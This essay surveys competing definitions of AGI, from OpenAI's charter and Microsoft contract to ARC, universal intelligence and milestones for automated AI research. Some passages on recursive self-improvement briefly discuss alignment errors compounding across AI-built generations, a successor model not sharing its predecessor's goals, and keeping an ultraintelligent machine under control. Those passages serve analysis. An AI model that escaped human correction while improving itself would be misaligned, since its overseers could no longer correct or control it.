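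Almost every word of the charter's definition is open to interpretation. It doesn't specify how long a "highly autonomous" system must work on its own or how much supervision it can have. For example, a system might draft a contract alone but need a lawyer to approve it, and the charter doesn't settle whether that is autonomous enough.

"Outperform" could refer to quality, speed or cost. An AI accountant that costs a hundredth as much as a human one but makes slightly more mistakes outperforms people on cost but not on accuracy. "Humans" could mean average workers or the best ones, with or without AI tools of their own. For example, Morris and colleagues say it would be uninformative to compare a self-driving car's safety with that of a driver who had no modern driver-assistance technology.

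Whether a system can do "most" work depends on how work is measured. In a hypothetical economy of 100 workers, 60 do manual jobs for £25,000 a year and 40 do office jobs for £60,000. A system that outperforms all the office workers would cover 62% of the work measured by pay, but only 40% measured by number of workers.

"Economically valuable work", taken literally, includes nursing, building and cooking. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant to include physical work, since the company closed its robotics division in 2021. They also point out that some tasks that require intelligence, such as artistic creation, may have no clear market value. The value of work also changes as machines take it over. If AI makes translation almost free, translation becomes a smaller share of the economy, and the work people still do becomes a larger share. A system could then outperform people at most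 of the work that was valuable in 2018, but never at most of the work that is valuable in the current year. Goldfeder and colleagues call the definition impossible to assess because examiners would have to test a system against an ever-growing set of tasks.

Morris and colleagues also object that a system must be in use before it produces economic value, and that legal or social barriers may keep a capable system out of use. This objection seems less serious, because the charter mentions outperforming people, not replacing them, and a system can outperform people in a trial without anyone employing it.

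The charter's definition roughly means AI that can do most jobs better than people. Meeting it would not imply that most jobs are about to disappear, because customers may prefer a human teacher and regulators may insist on a human surgeon. To judge whether a system had met the definition, forecasters would need a fixed list of work, a unit for measuring "most" and a standard of performance.

### The Microsoft contract

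OpenAI and Microsoft had a strong reason to make the definition workable, because for years a great deal of money depended on it. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes a provision under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. This gave OpenAI an incentive to declare AGI early and Microsoft an incentive to dispute it. Such a financial interest makes a definition less suitable as a public standard, though, as Aguilera Briones says, it doesn't make the definition false.

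Microsoft and OpenAI's 2019 contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in the court case between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), it defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's charter uses the same wording but says "systems" instead of "a system", so a large collection of specialist programs might meet the charter's definition but not the contract's.

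Under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reportedly achieve AGI only when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits, the maximum to which its earliest investors were entitled. The Information, a technology news site, described the agreement in December 2024, citing documents that OpenAI had given to investors.

Profit is easier to measure than "most economically valuable work", but it doesn't show how much of that work a system can do. A narrow system could pass by designing one enormously profitable drug, while a general system might never pass if competition kept its price low. Because the reported condition was the ability to generate the profits, someone would still have had to estimate future earnings.

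In October 2025 the two companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). They would share revenue until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until the end of 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would last through 2032 even if AGI came earlier, so Microsoft would lose less from a declaration than before.

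The announcement didn't name the panel's members or give criteria for the panel, so outsiders couldn't predict its decision from any published rule. A panel can still settle a dispute without a precise definition, much as a jury decides whether a driver took reasonable care. Two months before the announcement, Altman had said that AGI was "not a super useful term", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless*.

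On 27 February 2026, as OpenAI announced new funding and partners, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged, but they did not repeat the definition (OpenAI, 2026).

Two months later, on 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced another amendment. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, and the payments would be capped and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) both conclude from the quoted phrase that the AGI condition is gone.

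Its removal doesn't prove that the definition was impossible to apply. Ordinary commercial motives may explain much of the change, since OpenAI said it wanted simplicity and certainty, and the same amendment allowed it to sell all its products through Microsoft's competitors. Even so, the companies had good reason to find a test that both could accept, and they tied the payments to a calendar date instead.

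### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They wanted a definition that didn't refer to jobs or people. An agent is anything that chooses actions, and its environment is everything it interacts with, including games, puzzles and physical surroundings. After each action, the agent receives an observation and a reward from the environment. The reward is a number that indicates how well the agent is doing, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can.

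Their example is a guessing game. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and the player guesses whether there will be 0, 1 or 2 heads and wins both coins if the guess is correct. With fair coins the best guess is always 1, which is right half the time. But if each coin lands heads 80% of the time, two heads come up in 64% of rounds (0.8 × 0.8) and one head in only 32%. An intelligent player would notice the bias after some rounds and switch to guessing 2.

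The formal measure adds up an agent's success in every possible environment of this kind:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all μ in E

- π is the agent.
- μ is one environment, such as the guessing game.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate, provided that the total reward in each is bounded.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
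- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

The term 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, while one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Legg and Hutter explain in *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) that some such weighting is unavoidable because infinitely many environments cannot all be weighted equally. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) notes that favouring simple environments also rewards agents that follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. A chess program gets a low score however well it plays, because it earns very little reward outside chess-like environments.

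Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, for humans or machines. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) traces the difficulty to K. Proving that a program is the shortest one that simulates an environment requires ruling out every shorter program, but there is no general method for telling whether a program that is still running will ever stop (the halting problem, which Turing showed to be unsolvable in 1936). The paper describes a computable alternative that replaces K with a weighting in favour of environments that are quick to compute, though this is no longer quite the same measure.

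The formula has theoretical value because it doesn't require comparison with humans and it defines "general" exactly, which no list of jobs or school subjects does. It also identifies the most intelligent possible agent, a theoretical one called AIXI that Hutter had designed earlier. But it sets no threshold for AGI, so even with a perfect calculation, a forecaster couldn't tell when AGI had arrived.

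The informal version is short and easy to remember, but readers are most likely to misunderstand the word "goals". In the formula, a goal is only a stream of numbers from outside the machine, whereas the word may suggest that the machine has wishes of its own.

### Skill-acquisition efficiency and ARC-AGI

Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, since the child can do less but may learn faster. They conclude that solving a hard problem immediately depends on experience, and that intelligence is more about adapting quickly. François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, made this idea central to his own definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019).

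Chollet argues that skill at a known task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can build the solution into the program, such as rules for good play in an early chess computer, or supply an enormous number of examples. Either way, the intelligence may belong to the developers. He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills across some range of tasks. The measure has to account for what the system knew at the start (its "priors"), how much practice it had (its experience), and how far the new tasks differ from that practice.

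Suppose two people learn Portuguese to the same standard. One already spoke Spanish and took 500 lessons, while the other spoke only Korean and took 50. A test of skill would rate them equally. By Chollet's definition, the Korean speaker showed more intelligence because they started with less relevant knowledge and needed less practice.

Chollet rejects Legg and Hutter's idea of measuring all intelligence on one absolute scale. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that all problem-solving methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. A method can do better than chance only by suiting some problems more than others, and he argues that this is true of human intelligence too. People are good at finding a short route between points on a map, but when researchers asked them for the longest route, they did worse than one of the simplest possible computer rules.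 People can also pack shapes into a flat space and, with more difficulty, into a box, but they are practically helpless in four dimensions.

He compares general intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb mountains, but can't survive unaided on Venus. He thinks "general" can only mean broad within a chosen range, and that the sensible range for AI is human tasks.

A fair test must then give people and machines the same starting knowledge. Chollet uses the theory of Core Knowledge from developmental psychology, which identifies four kinds of understanding that people seem to be born with: objects (which persist and hold together), agents (which pursue goals), small numbers, and basic geometry. His test excludes everything learned later, such as language, arrows or the concept of a cat.

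The test is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now called ARC-AGI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. For example, the "after" grids might have every closed outline filled with yellow and every open one unchanged. Most people would work out this rule after two or three examples. *PotARCin* (2026) explains that the examples in each puzzle serve as the experience in Chollet's definition, and the rule is the skill.

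The first version, ARC-AGI-1, was hard for leading models for several years. Newer models that reason at length before answering have nearly solved it, which led to ARC-AGI-2 and then ARC-AGI-3. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% on the competition's private puzzles, according to Aguilera Briones, but GPT-5.5 later reached 85% on ARC-AGI-2.

The meaning of these gains is less clear. *A Neural Affinity Framework for Abstract Reasoning* (2025) argues that statistical pattern matching is ineffective with so few examples. If so, the reasoning models must be doing something more. But developers can also generate large numbers of practice puzzles. The paper uses a puzzle generator to give its models the prior knowledge that ARC assumes, and heavier practice of this kind would raise a model's skill without improving its ability to learn.

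The headline score also leaves out efficiency. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the tests, finds that systems with similar accuracy differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. By Chollet's definition, two such systems may differ greatly in intelligence. The cost of solving a puzzle is only a rough substitute for the quantities he wanted to control, because it leaves out everything a model learned in training. *PotARCin* also questions whether a model that produces the right grid has learned the rule well enough to use it in closely related tasks.

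The definition "good at learning new things from a few examples" is easy to explain, and most people have met someone who fits it. They may be surprised that, under this definition, a system that can already do every office job but learned to do so from trillions of words could rate below one that knows little and learns fast. A forecaster can easily check whether a model has scored 85% on a particular ARC test, but no ARC score is equivalent to AGI. Newer versions of the test have followed as models improved, so a forecast has to specify which version it concerns.

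### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, accept most of Chollet's argument but draw a more radical conclusion. They say that if people aren't general, it makes no sense to use human abilities as the model of generality or to make "general" intelligence the field's goal. They propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" (SAI) instead. An SAI could learn to outperform people at anything people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They measure it by how fast it acquires new skills.

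Goldfeder and colleagues use chess as their main example. Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best human player ever, loses to programs that are no longer difficult to write. They conclude that he is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it. Evolution made people good at what they needed to survive, and people don't notice the limits of their abilities because they have no experience of what lies beyond them.

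Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk had already objected that this line of argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that the human brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have limited time and memory and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. This is correct, but every physical computer has the same limitation, so the reply only shows that human intelligence isn't universal. It can still be called general, because the word doesn't ordinarily mean "covering everything".

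They also argue that specialised systems will outperform general ones. A system with a fixed amount of energy has less for each task as it takes on more tasks, so they don't expect one system to be the best at both predicting the shapes of proteins and folding laundry. AlphaFold, which does the first, shows how well a specialised design can work. But they allow for a single system that sends each task to a specialised part of itself, which could look from the outside much like what other researchers call AGI.

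Goldfeder and colleagues require a definition to be feasible, consistent and assessable, and find that the other definitions fail. In their view, Legg and Hutter's isn't feasible, Chollet's is inconsistent because he calls human intelligence general only "in a limited sense", and OpenAI's isn't assessable. They reject the DeepMind levels, proposed by Morris and colleagues, as unfeasible because the levels focus on present performance instead of adaptation. This is a little unfair, since Morris and colleagues include learning new skills among the abilities a general system must have.

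SAI has trouble with the same requirements. It does not define what makes a task useful or give a unit for speed, such as hours, examples or computing power. Its metric also does not specify a starting point, so a model whose training included a million chess games will appear to learn chess very quickly. Chollet addresses this problem by allowing for prior knowledge and experience.

The name may also mislead people outside the field. "Superhuman" suggests a machine that already surpasses everyone, but an SAI could start out worse than a beginner at a given task, as long as it overtook the best people after learning. A forecaster couldn't tell when an SAI had arrived under this definition, because nobody can test "any task humans can do". A forecaster could instead ask a narrower question, such as whether by 2030 a system will learn each of 20 newly invented games within a day and then beat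 the best human players. That would measure speed of adaptation fairly directly, though only for games.

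## Definitions based on AI that improves itself

Goldfeder and colleagues would measure how quickly a system learns any useful task. Self-improvement definitions concern only AI research, because success at it could improve performance at all other tasks.

The argument for using self-improvement as the threshold is that it would remove a human limit on AI progress. A few thousand people do most of the work of improving AI, and their numbers and working hours limit how fast it improves. If AI could do that work, the main limit would be the supply of computers, because copying a model is much quicker than training a scientist.

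AI could reach this point while still failing at things that most people find easy. AI research doesn't require folding laundry, so a system that couldn't do it might still take over the research. If a test required AI to match a person in every domain, AI might not pass until perhaps several generations after it had begun designing its own successors. The gaps might also close quickly. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, writes in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that she expects automated research to produce systems that can learn new skills, including controlling robots, from far less data than today's systems need.

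The threshold also matters for safety. In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) worries about errors building up when AI systems train one another. He imagines a method of keeping AI systems to their intended aims that is 99.9% accurate in each generation. If the errors compound, its accuracy falls to about 95% after 50 generations (0.999^50) and about 61% after 500. When humans develop the systems, they have a chance to correct mistakes between generations.

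### Good's ultraintelligent machine and seed AI

I. J. Good described self-improving machines more than once. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture at IBM, he said that once people had designed a machine that was "good enough", they could have it design an even better one (Good, 1959). He said an "explosion" would follow, and machines would take over all the problems of science and technology.

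His better-known version, from 1965, begins by defining an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". He called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Gizmodo points out that people who quote this line usually leave out the condition.

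The 1959 version only required the machine to be good enough at designing machines. The 1965 version raised the threshold to outdoing everyone at every intellectual activity, which is closer to superintelligence than to most current definitions of AGI.

Good's use of "unquestionably" also depends on an assumption. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers treats Good's passage as the basic argument and calls this assumption the proportionality thesis. It holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Without it, the improvement could level off. Suppose a machine designs a successor that is 10% more capable, which designs one that is 5% more capable, and each later gain is half the one before. However many successors followed, none would be more than about 21% more capable than the first machine.

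The writer and AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky brought the phrase "recursive self-improvement" into use. In a chapter of the book that Goertzel had needed a title for, Yudkowsky defined a "seed AI" as one "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". The economist Tom Cunningham quotes this in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a collection drawn from 28 works. A seed AI could start well below human ability, but Yudkowsky expected true recursive self-improvement only after it reached general intelligence. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described an early AI that designs an improved version of itself, and thought the process might continue long enough to cause an intelligence explosion.

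Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, reserves "recursive" for a system that "gets better at getting better", and in 2015 he knew of no working example. Inventing a faster kind of memory would count, but buying more memory wouldn't. Plenty of ordinary software changes or improves itself without meeting this definition. Yampolskiy gives the example of a computer virus that rewrites its code to avoid detection but becomes no more capable. Other programs tune their own settings and do improve, but they soon use up the easy gains. A program that speeds up other programs might make itself 20% faster when first run on its own code, 3% faster the second time, and no faster after a few more rounds.

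### From rewriting code to doing a company's work

In 2008, Yudkowsky pictured an AI "rewriting your own source code in RAM", meaning that it edits the program it is running on. This fit the idea that intelligence is a clever piece of code. But today's models store their abilities in billions of numbers set by training, and the program that runs them is comparatively short. Getting a much better model normally means training one, so an AI that did this itself would have to do the work of an AI company, which includes collecting data, writing code, running experiments and deciding which results to trust.

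Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, argues that automated research isn't recursive self-improvement (RSI) in Yudkowsky's sense and has importantly different consequences. A forum post, *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, calls the two kinds "easy" and "hard" RSI. GPT-5 training GPT-6 from scratch would be easy RSI, while hard RSI would require GPT-5 to change its own design without losing any of its memories or goals. The post's author suspects that hard RSI may be impossible with neural networks.

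The difference affects safety. A model that trains a successor faces the same problem as human developers, because the new system may not share its goals. The model might then have a reason to help people slow development. The author thinks hard RSI would avoid this danger, but only because the post defines it as leaving the system's goals unchanged. A real system that redesigned itself might change its goals by mistake.

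Yampolskiy used the term "indirect" recursive improvement for people and AI tools developing better AI together, but he doubted that this was self-improvement while the scientists themselves stayed the same. In 2021 Karnofsky described a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", or PASTA, which could be one system or a collection of systems. In definitions like his, what improves may be a laboratory or a whole industry, so the word "self" has become misleading. This newer meaning fits the way companies now build AI, and most current forecasts use it.

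### Three meanings of recursive self-improvement

People who use the phrase for automated research may still mean any of three things:

- AI speeds up human researchers, who continue to direct the work.
- AI could build its successor without human help.
- Each improvement in AI brings the next one sooner, so progress accelerates.

Clark (2026), in issue 460 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, gives two definitions of recursive self-improvement (RSI). In the "maximalist" version, an AI system is "smart enough to autonomously design its own successor". The "prosaic" version is "a compounding speedup of the productivity of the AI labs themselves". Clark wrote on 8 June 2026 that there was evidence, though not conclusive, that prosaic RSI had started at Anthropic.

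Four days earlier, he and Marina Favaro had published Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor" and adds, "We are not there yet." The two statements are consistent because the essay uses the phrase only for what Clark calls the maximalist version. But someone who read both without checking the definitions could reasonably think he had changed his mind.

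Clark's prosaic version also combines speeding up human researchers with acceleration. His main evidence is that Anthropic's engineers now produce eight times as much code, a figure the company thinks overstates the gain in productivity. Even a true eightfold gain would show only that people were working faster. For the gain to compound, the faster work would have to lead to better models that sped up the work again.

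AI could build its successor without human help even if progress did not accelerate. A fully automated laboratory might take one year to produce a slightly better model and two years to produce the next, because the easy discoveries had already been made. Progress could also accelerate while people remain in charge. In the future that Anthropic considers most likely, people still choose research directions and judge results, but the efficiency gains compound.

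When AI speeds up only part of a project, the remaining work limits the overall gain. If coding takes half the time on a project and AI makes it 100 times faster, the project still takes 50.5% as long as before, which is less than a twofold speed-up. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into a version of it, since its engineers now produce code faster than people can review it.

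Some economists look for acceleration in the whole economy instead. Cunningham quotes Tom Davidson, who defines "explosive growth" as growth in world output of more than 30% a year, and William Nordhaus, who defines a "Singularity" as economic growth above 20% a year. These measures may be easier to check, though they would not detect an AI that had taken over its own development but not yet affected much of the economy.

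### Milestones for automated research

Forecasters have divided the path to automated AI research and development (AI R&D) into quantitative milestones. One set comes from AI 2027, a detailed scenario published in April 2025. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) define its milestones by the skill, speed and number of AI workers a company could run. In December 2025, the group behind the scenario replaced one milestone, the "superhuman coder", with a less demanding "automated coder" (AI Futures, 2025).

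Cunningham also quotes definitions from two 2025 papers by Forethought, a research organisation, on "AI Systems for AI R&D Automation" (ASARA). Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson wrote one, and Davidson and Tom Houlden wrote the other.

| Milestone | Defined by | What the AI must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Kokotajlo and Lifland | On 5% of the company's computing power, run as 30 agents for each human researcher, with each agent completing the coding tasks in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best coder |
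| Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo and Lifland | Do the whole job of the best human AI researcher, with the same multiples for speed and number of agents |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Kokotajlo and Lifland | Exceed the best researcher's skill by twice as much as the best exceeds the company's median researcher, with the same multiples |
| Automated coder | AI Futures | On 5% of the computing power, do as much coding alone as today's human coders would do without AI |
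| ASARA | Eth and Davidson | Substitute for any remote R&D worker at the leading AI companies |
| ASARA, stronger version | Davidson and Houlden | Replace every researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking at 30 times human speed |

The multiples make the AI 2027 milestones very demanding. A company with 200 researchers would need to be able to run 6,000 agents, each doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as its best coder. Together they would do as much coding as 180,000 copies of that person.

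Even so, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that a superhuman coder would make research on better AI methods only about five times as fast, because experiments would still take time to run and people would still have to choose and interpret them. Kokotajlo and Lifland call this speedup the "AI R&D progress multiplier" and define it as the number of weeks a company would need without AI help to make the progress it makes in one week with that help. The multiplier excludes the effect of buying many more chips. For the superhuman AI researcher, which would also choose the experiments, they guess a multiplier of 25.

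The figure of 30 refers to how quickly the agents finish tasks in AI 2027, but to how fast they think in Davidson and Houlden's definition. A system that thought 30 times as fast as a person but spent most of the day waiting for experiments would fit only the second description. The original ASARA definition requires no particular speed, so two forecasts for "ASARA" may concern very different systems.

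AI Futures also lowered the requirement for its superhuman AI researcher. In the newer model, the system has to match a team of human researchers who are all as skilled as the project's best, but it no longer has to be 30 times faster and more numerous.

### One laboratory, without its people and without its AI

Cotra's milestones depend on how much a sector's output would fall if it lost all its people or all its machines. In farming, her first example, removing tractors and harvesters would probably cut output by well over 90%, but removing the people would cut it by 100%, because the machines can't farm alone. The two losses can add up to more than 100% because people and machines make each other more productive.

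She defines three milestones:

- **Adequacy:** removing all the humans would cut output by less than 100% for the first time. The machines can just about keep going alone.
- **Parity:** removing the AI would slow progress more than removing the humans.
- **Supremacy:** removing the humans would increase output.

The table uses invented numbers to show an imaginary AI laboratory at each of these stages. Its staff, working without AI, always make 10 units of progress a month.

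| Stage | People and AI together | AI alone | People alone | Loss from removing people | Loss from removing AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 20 | 0 | 10 | 100% | 50% |
| Adequacy | 25 | 1 | 10 | 96% | 60% |
| Parity | 50 | 12 | 10 | 76% | 80% |
| Supremacy | 200 | 210 | 10 | None (5% gain) | 95% |

Before adequacy, AI has doubled the laboratory's speed, but if the staff went home, the agents would get stuck and progress would stop. At adequacy, the agents could continue without the staff, but progress would slow by 96%, so a sensible manager would keep the staff working.

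At parity, the AI working alone has just overtaken the people working alone, at 12 units to 10. Parity requires only this, because both losses are measured from the same total. Sending the staff home would still cut progress by about three-quarters. They might, for example, be choosing the experiments while the agents do most of the other work. AI Futures' automated coder is roughly parity for coding alone, since it compares AI working without people to people working without AI.

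Once AI reaches supremacy, the human staff hinder its work. Cotra compares this to chess, where a person paired with a computer can do no better than accept every move it suggests.

Cotra had earlier defined "full automation of AI R&D" as the point at which the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and lose less than 25% of its speed. This point falls between parity and supremacy. If the imaginary laboratory made 100 units of progress a month with its staff and 80 without them, it would qualify. The 25% threshold is "pretty arbitrary", as she says, but an explicit threshold is still better for forecasting than an unstated one.

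These tests are clear but hard to run, because no company is likely to stop all its staff from working just to see what happens. Adequacy is especially hard to observe, since nobody would hand over research to AI that could barely do it. In April 2026, Cotra thought that research would halt within weeks if AI agents worked alone, but she wouldn't have been "totally shocked" to learn that they had already reached adequacy. A company could try a smaller test by giving agents a fixed share of its computers for a month without human help. The result might not hold for a whole laboratory, where projects run for longer and depend on one another.

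### Definition or prediction

Good defined his ultraintelligent machine by its superiority to people, not by its ability to improve itself, and then predicted that it would design better machines. Yudkowsky also expected general intelligence to come before self-improvement. If they were right, self-improvement is a consequence of AGI, and people need some other definition to say when AGI has arrived. Good's 1959 version better supports using self-improvement as the threshold, because in it the machine's skill as a designer sets off the explosion.

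The ability to build a successor unaided can serve as a definition of AGI, because it is a capability like any other. Accelerating AI progress is better treated as a prediction, since it also depends on chips, electricity and how hard the next discoveries are. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, cites "data and compute bottlenecks" as obstacles to acceleration, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. If two companies ran the same model and one had ten times as many chips, progress might accelerate at that company and stall at the other. It would be odd to call the model AGI at only one of them.

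Cotra's milestones have a milder form of this problem, because the output of AI working alone depends on how many computers the laboratory has. They therefore describe a laboratory or a sector better than they describe a model. Speeding up human researchers is too weak a criterion to define AGI, because better programming tools have done that for decades.

### Whether a narrow research system would count

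A system could perhaps automate AI research without being general in the ordinary sense. Clark argues that most progress in AI comes from unglamorous engineering, in which researchers make some part of a system larger, see what breaks, fix it and repeat, and that ideas as important as the Transformer are rare. In May 2026 he thought AI couldn't yet invent radical new ideas but might be able to automate its own development without them, though more slowly. On this view, a system that could only tune and test training methods might build its own successor even if it couldn't write a decent letter. It would then meet a self-improvement definition of AGI but fail nearly every human-level one.

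The difficulty is that an AI researcher's job is quite broad. Anthropic describes how its employees progress from fixing a faulty button, to investigating why a network slows down, to deciding what a team should build next quarter. The last requires judgement about what is worth doing, which is a very different skill from writing code. In *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction*, a contributor suggests reading each AI 2027 milestone as a requirement for the weakest skill that would otherwise hold up the work. On this reading, a system that wrote perfect code but couldn't tell a real result from a mistake would not be a superhuman AI researcher.

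People who follow the subject closely disagree about how broad this makes the milestone. In the discussion of *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, one participant thought a superhuman AI researcher would have to be better than people "at basically everything except vision". Another was startled and would never have guessed this was the intended meaning. The reply was that the milestone covers everything researchers and engineers at AI companies currently do to make AI better at AI research.

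A narrow research system might not stay narrow, but that possibility does not make it general. The company using it would presumably want it to build more general models, and Anthropic expects the skills needed for automated AI research to transfer to other sciences. Both expectations are reasonable. AI Futures separates research ability from general ability by setting a different milestone for AI that could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, and describes its model's conversion from one ability to the other as "very rough".

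If AGI means broad ability, a narrow system that built its successor would not be AGI, however important it was. Self-improvement definitions work better for identifying an important event than for describing a general machine.

### As hard to pin down as AGI

By the summer of 2026, critics were complaining that recursive self-improvement (RSI) had inherited AGI's problems. TechCrunch's *RSI is the new AGI* (2026) calls it "just as hard to pin down" in its full headline. The article reports that experts convened by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology were sharply divided in their assessments. It also quotes a list of Claude's weaknesses as an employee, including judgement and managing a vague week-long task, and argues that a self-directed system needs exactly these abilities. Willison made a similar joke about OpenAI, calling RSI "their new AGI" after the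 company published two pieces on it in one day.

Commercial motives may add to the confusion. The Batch quotes Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor, who saw "some marketing" in Anthropic's account along with "a lot of very sincere beliefs". When a company says it sees early signs of recursive self-improvement, it may mean that its engineers are working faster, while readers may imagine a machine that no longer needs engineers.

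News reports have mixed the meanings in the same way. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) applied the term to AI "contributing to speeding up" AI research, and also reported Clark's forecast of a model that fully trains its successor. Scientific American described Anthropic's idea as AI systems building their successors "with little human input", although Anthropic's definition requires full autonomy. Two economists wrote in METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that differing definitions had caused "a lot of confusion".

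The complaint is fair about the phrase, but much less so about the milestones. OpenAI's charter definition of AGI covers most of the work in an economy, whereas Cotra's definition of full automation covers one workplace with a known staff and a known supply of computers. A forecaster would have to name the company, choose benchmarks to measure its progress and say how large a loss of speed is acceptable. Those choices are debatable, but the charter's definition leaves far more choices open.

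The workplace also belongs to a private company, and outsiders can't see how much of its research depends on people. A forecasting question would have to rely on the company's own figures or on an inspector with access to them, and the company may have a financial interest in the answer.

A definition for the public can be less detailed. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes Clark's version, that "each new version of Claude could be built by the version before it". Almost anyone can understand this, and it doesn't suggest that a single machine keeps making itself smarter. The definition should also include his next phrase, "without human involvement", because AI that only helps to build its successor is a much smaller achievement.

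## The case for dropping the term

Some researchers think people should stop using the term AGI, however it is defined. Their strongest argument is that the word now hides disagreements. Two people can discuss "AGI" for an hour with quite different machines in mind, when a narrower term would have served both better.

### Clear only from a distance

In *The term AGI is almost useless*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner compares AGI to a cloud of related ideas. In the early 2000s, when AI systems did single jobs such as filtering spam, the cloud was so far away that pointing towards it was enough. She thinks AI is now inside the cloud, because today's systems meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others'. Serious people claimed in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026 that AGI had arrived, while others thought it was at least a decade away.

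Toner imagines three people who use the term and believe they agree. One means o3, OpenAI's 2025 model, with access to tools. Another means AI that could run civilisation without humans, and the third means a machine that works exactly like a human brain and is conscious.

A common reply is that many useful words are vague. Toner agrees, giving love, justice and freedom as examples, but she argues that a vague word helps only while listeners understand it in roughly the same way, and that they no longer understand "AGI" that way.

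A defender of the term could compare AGI to the destination of a long drive. Someone driving from Chicago to the San Francisco Bay Area has to know to head west, but doesn't need to know whether Santa Cruz counts as part of the Bay Area until they arrive.

This fits Toner's cloud comparison quite well. People still disagree about how close AGI is, and the repeated arguments about whether it has arrived suggest that it is close enough for the term's unclear boundaries to matter. For anyone forecasting when AGI will arrive, those boundaries matter however far away it is. The comparison is a good defence of using the term to name a direction, but it doesn't help forecasters much.

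### Who gains from a vague word

In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), sociologist Alex Hanna and linguist Emily Bender make a political argument against the term. They call it a "vague signifier" for a technology that will somehow bring endless abundance. They say its definitions mainly suit the economic arrangements of the people trying to build AGI, and that the term helps those people raise billions while avoiding accountability.

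Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, has said that people shouldn't worry about AI's carbon emissions because AGI will solve climate change. Promises of AGI also helped to motivate Stargate, an AI infrastructure project announced in January 2025, and a ten-year ban on state AI laws that the US House of Representatives passed that year (the Senate later removed it). *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that uncertainty about what AGI is leads to uncertainty about what it would be used for, which leaves room for promises of almost any benefit.

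These are good reasons to distrust a company that says AGI is near, but they are weaker reasons to drop the word. A precise definition can serve a seller as well as a vague one. Hanna and Bender themselves describe the reported $100 billion profit test in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft as much better defined, and that test suited both companies very well.

A new word might not change much either. Hanna and Bender themselves say that "AI" once inspired the same awe, until marketing overexposed it. Newsio's *Sam Altman now says AGI is not a super useful term* (2025) reports that when OpenAI's Altman dismissed the term, he spoke instead of a "continuing exponential of model capability", which is no easier to check.

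### AGI as a research goal

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, object to AGI as the single aim of a whole field. They describe six "traps" that they think talk of AGI makes worse:

- **Illusion of consensus:** a familiar word makes researchers think they share a goal when they don't.
- **Bad science:** if the goal is vague, almost any result can count as progress towards it.
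- **Presumed neutrality:** a definition can look purely technical but contain a view about which abilities are valuable.
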